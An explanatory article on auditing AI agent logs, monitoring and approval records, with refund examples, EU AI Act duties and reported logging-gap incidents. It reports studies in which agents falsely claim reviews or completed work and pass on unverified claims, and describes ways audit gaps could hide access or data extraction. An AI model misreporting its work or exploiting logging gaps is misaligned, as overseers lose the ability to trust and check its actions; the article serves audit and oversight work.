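# Auditing the evidence behind AI deployments: are the logs, monitoring and authorisation records reliable?

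## What records does an AI deployment keep, and what makes them evidence?

An organisation that deploys an AI system can rarely watch everything the system does, so it relies on records: logs of the system's actions, monitoring alerts, staff approvals, and lists of the permissions the system held. Managers, customers, auditors and regulators use the same records to judge whether the system behaved as promised. As in bookkeeping, the party whose conduct is in question often kept the records. Auditing this evidence means testing whether the records are accurate and complete enough to support the conclusions people draw from them.

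Most of the difficulty arises with agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. An agent's language model only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, passes messages to and from it, carries out tool calls and usually writes the log. A record is any stored account of what a system did or had permission to do. A log is a record made of time-ordered entries, and a transcript is the log of one agent run.

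### One refund and the records it leaves

Suppose an online shop runs an AI customer-service agent, and on 4 March a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The shop lets the agent refund up to €100 on its own, but a member of staff must approve larger refunds first. The machine cost €180.

The harness sends the model a request containing the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model's reply includes a structured proposal to call the refund tool for this order and amount. Because €180 exceeds the limit, the harness places the case in a review queue before any money moves, and an employee reads it and clicks "approve". An authorisation server then issues a grant, which is a recorded permission stating who may do what and for how long. This grant allows the agent to refund €180 on this order within the next ten minutes. The harness calls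 the payment service through its API (the interface other programs use to reach it), the payment service checks the grant, and the bank debits the shop's account. Meanwhile, a monitor checks refund traffic. A monitor is a person, rule or model that examines activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. This one is a rule that flags every refund above €150, so it raises an alert.

| Record | Who writes it | Who could change it | What it shows directly |
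|---|---|---|---|
| Model request and reply | The model provider; the harness often keeps a second copy | The provider for its copy, the shop for its own | What went into the model and what the model proposed |
| Harness log | The harness | The shop's engineers, and the agent too if it can write to the folder that holds the log | What the harness noted at each step |
| Reviewer's decision | The review tool | The tool's administrators | That someone using a certain account clicked "approve" |
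| Grant | The authorisation server | The team that manages accounts and access | That a permission existed, with its scope and time limits |
| Tool or API log | The payment service | The payments team, or an outside processor | That a call arrived with these values |
| Monitoring alert | The monitor | The security team | That the rule fired |
| Bank entry | The bank | The bank | That money left the account |

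In a small firm, one administrator may hold the passwords to nearly everything in the table. The bank entry and the model provider's copy are then the only records that person can't reach. The review tool may be part of the agent's own chat window, in which case the click it logs is a confirmation but not by itself a grant of authorisation.

The second and third columns matter because whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). Zhao also observes that, by default, the agent's side writes the agent's log and nothing independent records each action. The refund is easier to check because banks keep ledgers for their own purposes. If the agent had only read a customer's file or deleted a draft, the harness log might be the only record.

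### The properties that auditors test

ISA 315, the international financial auditing standard on identifying risks of misstatement, distinguishes two properties of records that Zhao applies to AI agents. Occurrence means that every recorded event happened, and completeness means that the record includes every event within scope.

Auditors test occurrence and completeness by searching in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks a refund in the harness log and looks for it in the bank's list. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the bank's list and looks for each refund in the harness log, because starting from the log can't reveal refunds missing from it.

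In the coffee machine example, occurrence fails if the harness writes "refund issued" when it sends the call and the payment service then times out, because the log now records a refund that no customer received. Completeness fails if the harness crashes after the call but before writing its entry. The customer has the money and the log has no record of the refund, even though every entry in the log is true.

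Completeness also depends on what counts as an event. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for auditing agents, describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and obtains human approval on the second attempt. A log of completed actions would include the email but omit the blocked attempt, so an auditor could not distinguish an ordinary approved action from a retry that worked around the policy. In the refund example, the equivalent of the blocked email would be a first attempt at €480.

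Accuracy concerns the details inside an entry. If the harness log gives €18.00 for a refund that the bank shows as €180.00, the log includes the refund but has the wrong amount. Missing details cause a similar problem. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. They describe such an action as covered but not recoverable, because the auditor knows that something happened but cannot reconstruct what.

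Accountants use the term cut-off for whether an entry sits in the right period. For agents, the order of events matters too, because it can determine whether a safeguard worked. Suppose the payment service logs the refund at 14:05 and the review tool logs the approval at 14:07. Both events occurred and both entries have the right amount, but if the review tool's clock runs three minutes fast, the log wrongly shows the approval coming after the refund. The employee actually approved it at 14:04, in time to satisfy the rule. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for a standard log format, would have each entry state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif argues that an entry written afterwards can document the action but cannot prove that a check came before it. The recorder fills in this label itself, so the label helps only if it is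 accurate. The proposal therefore also includes an optional field for time stamps from an outside authority.

A record is authentic if it comes from the writer it names. Auditors test for this when they check whether a document is genuine. The approval of the €180 might show the right amount and time but still be inauthentic, because it names an employee who was at lunch while a colleague used her open session.

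Integrity means that entries have not changed since their author wrote them. It does not guarantee that they are true, although the two are easily confused. The mistaken €18.00 can stay in the log for years with its integrity intact, and better protection would not have caught it. An engineer who overwrites it with €180.00 makes the log more accurate but destroys its integrity, and the next auditor cannot know that the change was benign. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four steps, from a log that people can edit without detection to one with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

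### Auditing the agent and auditing its records

In an audit of behaviour, auditors check whether the agent refunded the right people the right amounts under the shop's rules. In an audit of the evidence, they check whether the records are fit to establish this. An agent that pays out €180 without approval fails the first audit, but if the log is complete and accurate, the records pass the second. If the agent behaved perfectly but the shop lost its authorisation log in a storage migration, the records fail even though the agent did nothing wrong. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a record-keeping finding, separate from any verdict on the agent, because permission may have been granted even if the surviving records don't show it.

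Nian and colleagues define auditing as the process of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and auditability as the property of a system that makes this possible. The goal is accountability, which means that someone can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible if it did not. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That seems right, but auditability does not guarantee accountability, because an organisation can keep excellent records that nobody with authority reads.

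An AI agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The deployer has to configure that logging for the task, set up alerts on the logs, and protect them, partly because they may contain customers' messages and other sensitive data. When agents hand work to one another, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

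### A control on paper and a control in use

The approval rule for refunds above €100 and the monitor are both controls, meaning measures meant to prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions. Control evidence consists of the records an organisation offers to show that a control exists and that it worked over a stated period. These two claims need separate proof, so auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness.

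To judge the design, the auditor reads the rule, inspects the payment service's configuration, perhaps follows one refund through, and asks whether the arrangement would stop an unapproved €180 refund if everyone used it as intended. To judge whether it operated throughout March, the auditor needs all or a sample of that month's refunds above €100, the approval for each, and the configuration's change history. Suppose an engineer switched the rule off on 9 March to clear a backlog and restored it two days later. Configuration exports from 1 March and 31 March would be identical, and both would be correct. The gap would appear only in the change history or in the refunds from those two days.

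Zhao describes a similar case, in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm can produce the list of tools the agent may use and a configuration with an approval step. These documents establish what the agent could do, but not whether a person approved every external email it sent in a particular month, because a configuration does not record emails.

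A control can also operate every day and still be badly designed. If reviewers see only the agent's own summary of the complaint, a month of on-time approvals is poor evidence that anyone checked whether the coffee machine was broken.

Some organisations offer design documents when they need proof of operation. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It calls instead for the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That list is better, but its first four items still describe design, and only the last comes close to showing that oversight took place.

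### Who relies on the records, and what the law requires

The shop's managers use the records to decide whether the agent should have a higher limit. A prospective business partner may ask for them before signing a contract, an external auditor may test them at the end of the year, and a regulator may demand them after an incident. Most of these readers never use the live systems and see only what the operator exports for them.

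The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems that it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. (The provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its name, and the deployer uses it.) Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not specify which component should write the log, or who besides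 the operator should hold a copy.

Article 19, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which can be longer, and other Union or national law can set a different one.

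An ordinary refund agent may well not count as high-risk, but if this one did, these duties would cover only the logs that the AI system itself generates. That excludes the bank entry and probably the payment service's log, although an auditor would want both to check the harness log. If six months was the appropriate period for keeping logs, an auditor doing an annual audit in January could also find that the log from the previous March had been lawfully deleted.

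Whether ordinary logs would satisfy Article 12 is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, from delegation, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. The reviewer's click on the €180 illustrates this concern, since the log records the click but not what the reviewer understood. The paper's account of how such work fails is plausible, but its reading of the law is untested because the duties do not yet apply.

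The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are linked to products covered by the laws in Annex I. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

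The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. However, they allow the Commission to limit specific requirements in a range of articles, including 12 and 19, for Annex I systems where sectoral product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

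Documents from 2026 are unreliable on these dates. Sharif's proposal is dated 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the amendment entered into force, but still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no retention period.

Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail on what to log, and two are close to completion. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page describes the first, ISO/IEC 24970, as an international standard covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. It has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, according to Zhao. Europe adopts the standard separately, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the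 European version. That would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline. The second, prEN 18229-1, is a draft European standard on logging within a wider framework for trustworthy AI, and its status on 29 September 2026 was "Under Approval".

It is uncertain how much the two drafts will settle. ISO's public summary does not mention who should write a log or whether a second party should keep a record to compare it with, and Zhao could not obtain the text of either draft. The related guidance Zhao read, including 2026 drafts from the US standards institute NIST and the internet standards body IETF, covers what a system should record or make possible. None of it specifies which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approved every refund above €100".

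## How do these records come to be wrong?

Errors can arise at any stage between an event and someone reading the log entry about it. The harness may never write the entry, may record what the agent reports without checking it, or may leave out a field that an auditor needs. Later, the storage system can lose the entry, someone can change it, or a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct entry. Protection at one stage doesn't fix faults from an earlier one, so preventing edits to a log doesn't help if the harness never wrote the entry.

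### The event never reaches the log

A log can be missing entries without showing any sign of a gap. This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, noticed that some of these entries were missing. He describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* how he could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot still produced the summary, but the log didn't show that it had accessed the file. The log therefore failed on completeness but not on occurrence, since the entries it did contain were true.

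An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read confidential files without leaving a record. Access could also go unrecorded by chance. Korman found the gap by accident, while trying to trigger log entries to test a product.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already shown the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for a year or more, and customers who didn't follow security news had no reason to recheck them. It is also unclear when the errors stopped, because Korman saw Copilot's behaviour change on 10 July, five weeks before the announced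 fix. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, notes that the reports describe no specific harm. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because the missing log entries are the ones that would have shown improper access.

A second Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, failed to log some changes to the agents that companies build with it. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions that Copilot Studio logs. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports a test of the log against that list. The testers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for late entries. Four kinds of listed event were missing from the log: changes to the agent's authentication, changes to its conversation logging, sharing and publication.

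These gaps were worse in combination. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the new version and then extracted data as an anonymous visitor. The log would have shown none of those changes. The separate record of users' interactions with Copilot would have missed the extraction, because Microsoft creates it only for logged-in users.

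Datadog found the gaps on 29 August 2025 and reported them on 2 September. Microsoft fixed them by 5 October, and a retest that month found all four kinds of event in the log. On 13 November two of them were missing again. In December Microsoft said it was preparing another fix, but on 2 March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Datadog Security Labs published its findings eight days later, the two events still appeared only occasionally or not at all. An auditor who tested the log in mid-October and relied on the result for the rest of the year would have been wrong within a month. Datadog sells security monitoring and benefits from findings like these, but Microsoft reproduced the original fault.

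Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that it was logging the event as intended and updated the documentation to match. The operator could therefore change the list that an auditor would use to check whether the logs were complete.

Sometimes records are incomplete because of how a harness handles ordinary traffic. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also saves neither when it rejects a call because of an invalid argument. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent as released, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. They found this out only because their test environment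 kept its own copy of the traffic between harness and model.

Across the five harnesses they studied, 33 of the 365 records that nobody had altered (9%) would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any other harness. A refused call changes nothing in the outside world, so its absence from the record may not matter to a developer fixing a bug. It does matter to an auditor who wants to know what the agent attempted, for the same reason that the blocked email matters in Nian and colleagues' example.

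A log can also contain every tool call and still miss what those calls do to the system. If an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes customer files, the harness may log the command that ran the script but none of the deletions. *ExecWeave* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents through several layers of software, calls this a gap between the meaning of an action and its effects on the running system.

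### The agent's own report enters the record as fact

Suppose the shop's agent never opens the photo in the coffee machine case but closes the case with the note "Photo checked, damage confirmed", which the harness copies into the case file. Occurrence holds in the transcript, because the agent did write those words, but fails in the case file, which records a check that never took place.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents claim to have reviewed files they never opened. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, each with a set of files small enough for the model to read in full. They used the transcripts to check which files each agent had opened, applying a lenient standard that counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line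 unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the unread files.

Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The figures depend partly on another language model, which classified the agents' claims. They are also poor predictors of how often a refund agent would invent a check, because long file reviews offer many chances to skip something.

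Coding agents also commonly make false claims in real software work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports, drawn from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, with the record of the work that preceded each report. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

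Most of these agents had done some of the work. In one session, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the developer wanted updated) stayed the same. An auditor who confirmed only that the tests had passed and the push had happened might well have accepted the report.

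In another session, a project had six to-do files and the agent added four. It reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, and the project's status file contained the wrong count until the developer questioned it. Agents that resume a job often rely on such files to learn what earlier sessions did, so they can repeat an earlier agent's mistake. Mistakes can also spread when one agent supervises others. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

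Handing a task to another system seems to make the problem worse. In an experiment for *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers withdrew a tool the agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show which had the larger effect. Organisations often create the same combination, for instance when a customer-service agent forwards a refund to the finance system and marks the case as closed.

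*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported and attributes 679 of them, or 10.3%, to agents misstating their own actions. One user found that an agent had reported a job complete but left one of 15 files unchanged. People rarely post about accurate reports, so these numbers show that the problem occurs in everyday use but don't measure how often.

### The entry lacks a field that someone later needs

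An entry with a missing field looks normal until someone needs that field. Suppose the refund agent's transcript shows two instructions to pay €180 and two responses. The shop may have paid the customer €360, or it may have paid once and recorded the payment twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that a transcript alone isn't enough to tell which happened. To find out, the shop needs each payment to have an identifier that appears in both its own log and the payment service's log. Auditors call this a correlation identifier because it lets them match entries in different records.

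The same work describes an agent that asks a ticketing service to open a support ticket. The service creates ticket 8421, but the agent's process crashes before it stores the result. A log with one entry per tool call may show only that something went wrong, and a restarted agent may open a second ticket. A log that records the request, the service's identifier and the storage of the result as separate steps would show where the sequence broke. The argument is plausible but rests on constructed examples, and the work acknowledges that the studies it draws on did not compare such logs with plain transcripts in a controlled test.

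Records also often omit the reason an action was allowed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request covered the recipient or which company policy permitted the message. Developers mostly design these histories to reproduce bugs, and a history may be complete for that purpose.

A version field can expose an error. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its result showed an older version of the code, and the new version hadn't started. Without that version field, the check would have looked like good evidence for the agent's claim.

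Records cause the most trouble in disputes when they don't identify who acted. If five employees share the login "refunds-desk", the record of the €180 approval shows only that one of them, or someone else who knew the password, clicked the button. The same uncertainty arises when several agents share one API key, the secret code that identifies a program to a service. In these cases the log correctly records the account but not which person or agent used it, so an auditor can't establish that the approval is authentic.

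Some missing identities can be recovered. On 27 August 2026, real-time audit logs at Contentful, a company that hosts website content, lacked the email addresses and usernames of the people whose actions they recorded. The entries still contained user IDs, according to a copy of the company's notice in Pulsetic's *Daily audit logs outage* (2026). A customer with a reliable list of which ID belonged to whom could fill in the names. Guessing at an identity is riskier, and *ExecWeave* argues that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown" because it can blame one agent for what another did. Investigators tend to follow up an "unknown" but may stop looking once they have a name, even if it is wrong.

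These faults mostly affect accuracy, and a count of entries won't reveal them, because the log may contain exactly one entry for every event.

### The entry disappears in transit or in storage

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI lost audit events from its API Platform, which businesses use to run its models in their own software. OpenAI (2026) traced the loss to its splitting of one large internal service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events, so it dropped them. The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation of API keys, the addition of users and changes to rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the models.

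Nobody at OpenAI noticed the problem for about three months. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted audit log monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. Customers reported the problem on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI had a fix running a little over two hours after it opened the incident.

OpenAI began to rebuild some of the lost events from its other data, but that data did not show who had made each change or from which network address. For six types of update, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. For example, if an administrator raised an agent's rate limit in December and lowered it again in January, the restored log would contain only the January change, without the administrator's name. An auditor would need to know which entries OpenAI had rebuilt, because a rebuilt log can look continuous and still omit the change under investigation.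 OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change records for the period, but this helps only customers who kept such records.

An overload can have a similar effect in much less time. Cloudflare (2024), which carries internet traffic for many websites, reported that over roughly three and a half hours on 14 November 2024 it lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers. Partial loss is harder to spot than a total outage, because a customer who still received some logs would have seen activity throughout, with nothing to show which requests were missing.

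Total losses are easier to recognise if someone looks. *Loss of Audit Event Data for Twiml Applications From July/15 to July/21* (2026) reports that Twilio, which provides phone and messaging services to other companies, had no audit events for one group of applications for a week. After a fault in May, the database provider Supabase warned customers that it could not guarantee recovery of all missing logs (*Log ingestion issues*, 2026). A customer's own log may not show such an incident, so an auditor should read the provider's notices for the whole audit period.

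Organisations also discard entries on purpose. Logs take up space and may contain personal data, so most systems delete or overwrite them after a set time. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, an incident responder at the security firm LevelBlue, describes cases in which employees used AI tools without their employer's approval. She says firewall records of connections to AI services can be the clearest evidence of what data left the company, but they have often expired before her team arrives. She also describes organisations that spend three days looking for a log and then report that they never stored it. These are one practitioner's impressions, without counts, but they show that an investigator needs the history of the logging settings to tell an expired log from one that never existed.

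Sampling discards entries too. A busy service may keep the full log of only one run in ten, which is enough to estimate average response times but a poor basis for finding rare violations. If ten refunds in a month went out without approval and each run had a one-in-ten chance of being kept, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that the system kept none of them. The log would then contain only genuine records of approved refunds.

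### Someone changes or deletes the entry later

Records can be changed later for legitimate reasons. A company may erase a customer's details to comply with privacy law, an engineer may correct a wrong amount, and software may reformat old entries when the company moves to a new database. People with administrative access can also remove entries that reflect badly on them, and so can an agent if the operator has given it write access to its own log. Any deletion damages the record's completeness as well as its integrity. Whatever the reason for a change, a reader usually sees only the latest version.

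Software can delete records by mistake. On 19 February 2026 PostHog, which sells tools for analysing how people use software, told customers that a possible database bug had deleted data that might not be recoverable, according to a copy of the notice published by IsDown (2026). PostHog's *Public post-mortems* lists a report on "Logs data loss" dated the following day.

### The record is right and the reader gets it wrong

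Managers usually read dashboards, monthly averages and, increasingly, AI-written summaries rather than logs, and each of these leaves something out. Suppose the shop made 620 refunds above €100 in March and staff approved 615 of them in advance. The dashboard correctly shows an approval rate of 99.2%. But the five unapproved refunds were all among the 40 above €100 that the agent made in the two days from 9 March, when the approval rule was off. The failure rate for those two days was 12.5%, and a manager who sees only the monthly average has no reason to check them.

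Providers' availability figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Response logs in the dashboard experiencing an elevated error rate* (2025), a notice about a 21-minute fault, includes a standing caution that OpenAI calculates availability across all customer tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' experience may differ. A shop therefore can't use the overall figure to prove that its own agent was available in a particular week, even though the figure is accurate.

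Filtered output can mislead agents as well as managers. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". From the one remaining line, the agent learned that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The line was true, but a program can find errors without fixing them.

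Errors can also enter the record when AI systems write summaries. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the transcripts correctly recorded which files the agents had opened, and the researchers used them to expose false claims in the agents' summaries. A manager who read only an agent's closing summary would have been misinformed, even though an accurate log was stored on the same computer.

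Another model can catch many of these errors by comparing the summary with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their own list of typical false claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their test, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was given only a one-line request to find such claims, it caught 60%. Both versions relied on the session's own records, so neither could account for events missing from them.

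### Accident, design and falsification

Some records are wrong by accident, as with OpenAI's missing setting. Others are incomplete because of design choices, such as short retention, sampling and Microsoft's decision not to create interaction entries for users who haven't logged in. Deliberate falsification can produce a log that looks the same. These causes can also combine. Microsoft's fault in Copilot was presumably an accident, but an employee who knew about it could use it on purpose to keep a request for a summary out of the log. The same entry would be missing if an innocent colleague had made the request.

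All three can leave an orderly log because a log contains only what its writer put there, and a skipped event leaves no blank line. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the harness assigns each number as it writes, because a skipped refund gets no number and the sequence still runs 41, 42, 43. A gap shows only if another component assigns the numbers before the point of failure, as a bank does with its payment references. Format checks have a similar weakness, since they test only the entries that are present and a false entry can be perfectly formatted.

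Dai and colleagues tested deliberate falsification by altering a coding harness called aider. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also ran a mathematical check for later changes to its records, and all 28 passed because they were false when first written and nobody had changed them since.

An auditor therefore shouldn't infer concealment from a gap or honesty from a tidy log, and usually has to look elsewhere for evidence of the cause. If the same action produces the same gap every time, as with SWE-agent's refused replies, a fault or a design choice is more likely, though someone may still have exploited it. If the gaps coincide with one person's unapproved refunds, falsification becomes more plausible. The cause affects how much of the remaining log the auditor can use, because a missing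 setting tends to affect certain types of event from a certain date, whereas a person can choose which entries to falsify.

Korman and the Datadog researchers found gaps because they had performed the actions themselves and so knew what the log should contain. Dai and colleagues knew this from a separate copy of the traffic. The checks below give auditors this knowledge in different ways. In one of them, the auditor and the organisation agree in advance on a harmless event, called a seeded test event, and send it through the live system to see whether it is recorded.

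| Failure | Property affected | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for an event | Completeness | Send a seeded test event and look for its entry; start from an outside list, such as the bank's, and look for each item in the log |
| Agent's unchecked claim in the record | Occurrence or accuracy | Trace the claim to a tool result, then confirm it in the system that the claim concerns |
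| Missing field | Accuracy; authenticity if the identity is missing or shared | Take a sample of entries and try to answer specific questions, such as who approved the refund and whether the customer received it twice |
| Loss in transit or storage | Completeness | Compare the number of entries per day for each type of event; read the provider's incident notices; compare with an outside list |
| Expiry or sampling | Completeness | Inspect the retention and sampling settings and their change history; find the oldest surviving entry |
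| Later change or deletion | Integrity; also completeness after a deletion | Compare the log with an earlier copy that its administrators cannot alter |
| Deliberate falsehood at the time of writing | Occurrence, accuracy or completeness | Compare the log in both directions with a record from a party outside the harness's control |
| Misreading of an accurate record | None in the record; the conclusion is wrong | Recalculate the figure from the underlying entries for the days and systems in question |

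## What must a claim say before records can settle it?

Before choosing among these checks, an auditor must know what the organisation claims. The online shop might tell customers that its agent is safe, that it logs every action, or that a person approves every large refund, but an auditor can't test any of these statements as worded.

"Our agent is safe" doesn't define safety, so no log entry can support or refute it. If the agent refunds €180 to the wrong customer and the shop recovers the money, one manager can call that a safety failure and another can call it proof that the controls work. "Every action is logged" sounds more factual but doesn't define an action. A log of only completed refunds satisfies the claim only if blocked attempts don't count as actions. The claim also doesn't specify a period or a log, and even if it did, the auditor couldn't confirm it from that log alone.

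### What an auditable claim contains

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule, which states how the records lead to a verdict.

For the shop, an auditable claim might be that every refund above €100 the agent made from 1 to 31 March fell within a grant an employee had already approved, as version 2 of the refund policy requires. The bank's list of debits would show the refunds, and the authorisation server's log would show the grants. Under the decision rule, one such refund without a previously approved grant would refute the claim.

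If a claim leaves out any of these details, the shop can dispute it later. If the shop raised its approval limit from €100 to €200 on 20 March, an unapproved refund of €180 on 25 March would break the old policy but comply with the new one. Without an agreed decision rule, the shop could argue that a click in the agent's chat window counted as approval even though the grant is missing.

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make. The last column shows what would remain unknown even if the auditor had all the evidence in the middle column.

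| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the model, its tools and each control, and match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged" | A match in both directions between the log and an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
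| "A person approves every external transmission" | A grant that a person approved, covering the details of each transmission and valid when it ran | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Checks against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is really tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
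| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The last row applies even to claims that come with precise figures. Zhao's own benchmark tests a set of rules for detecting excessive permissions on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The rules score 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scores 0.601. The rules score between 0.411 and 0.961 depending on the source, and on two of the six they do slightly worse than flagging everything. A buyer who saw only the overall score couldn't tell whether the rules would help with its kind of agent.

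### The test accountants apply before accepting work

The definition adapts the preconditions in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must establish that the parties' roles and the subject are suitable, that suitable criteria exist and will be available to the report's readers, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. The job must also have a rational purpose and end in a written report. In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject, and the records are the evidence.

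Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so "our agent is safe" isn't enough unless the client can define "safe". If the client can't meet the preconditions, the practitioner must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

The IAASB standard also addresses a weakness in Zhao's definition, which is that an operator could make a claim auditable by narrowing it until it covers almost nothing, such as only refunds above €5,000. Under the standard, criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers. If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole. An auditor of an agent could do this by printing the operator's original statement beside the narrower claim.

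### Three possible verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an authentic action in scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
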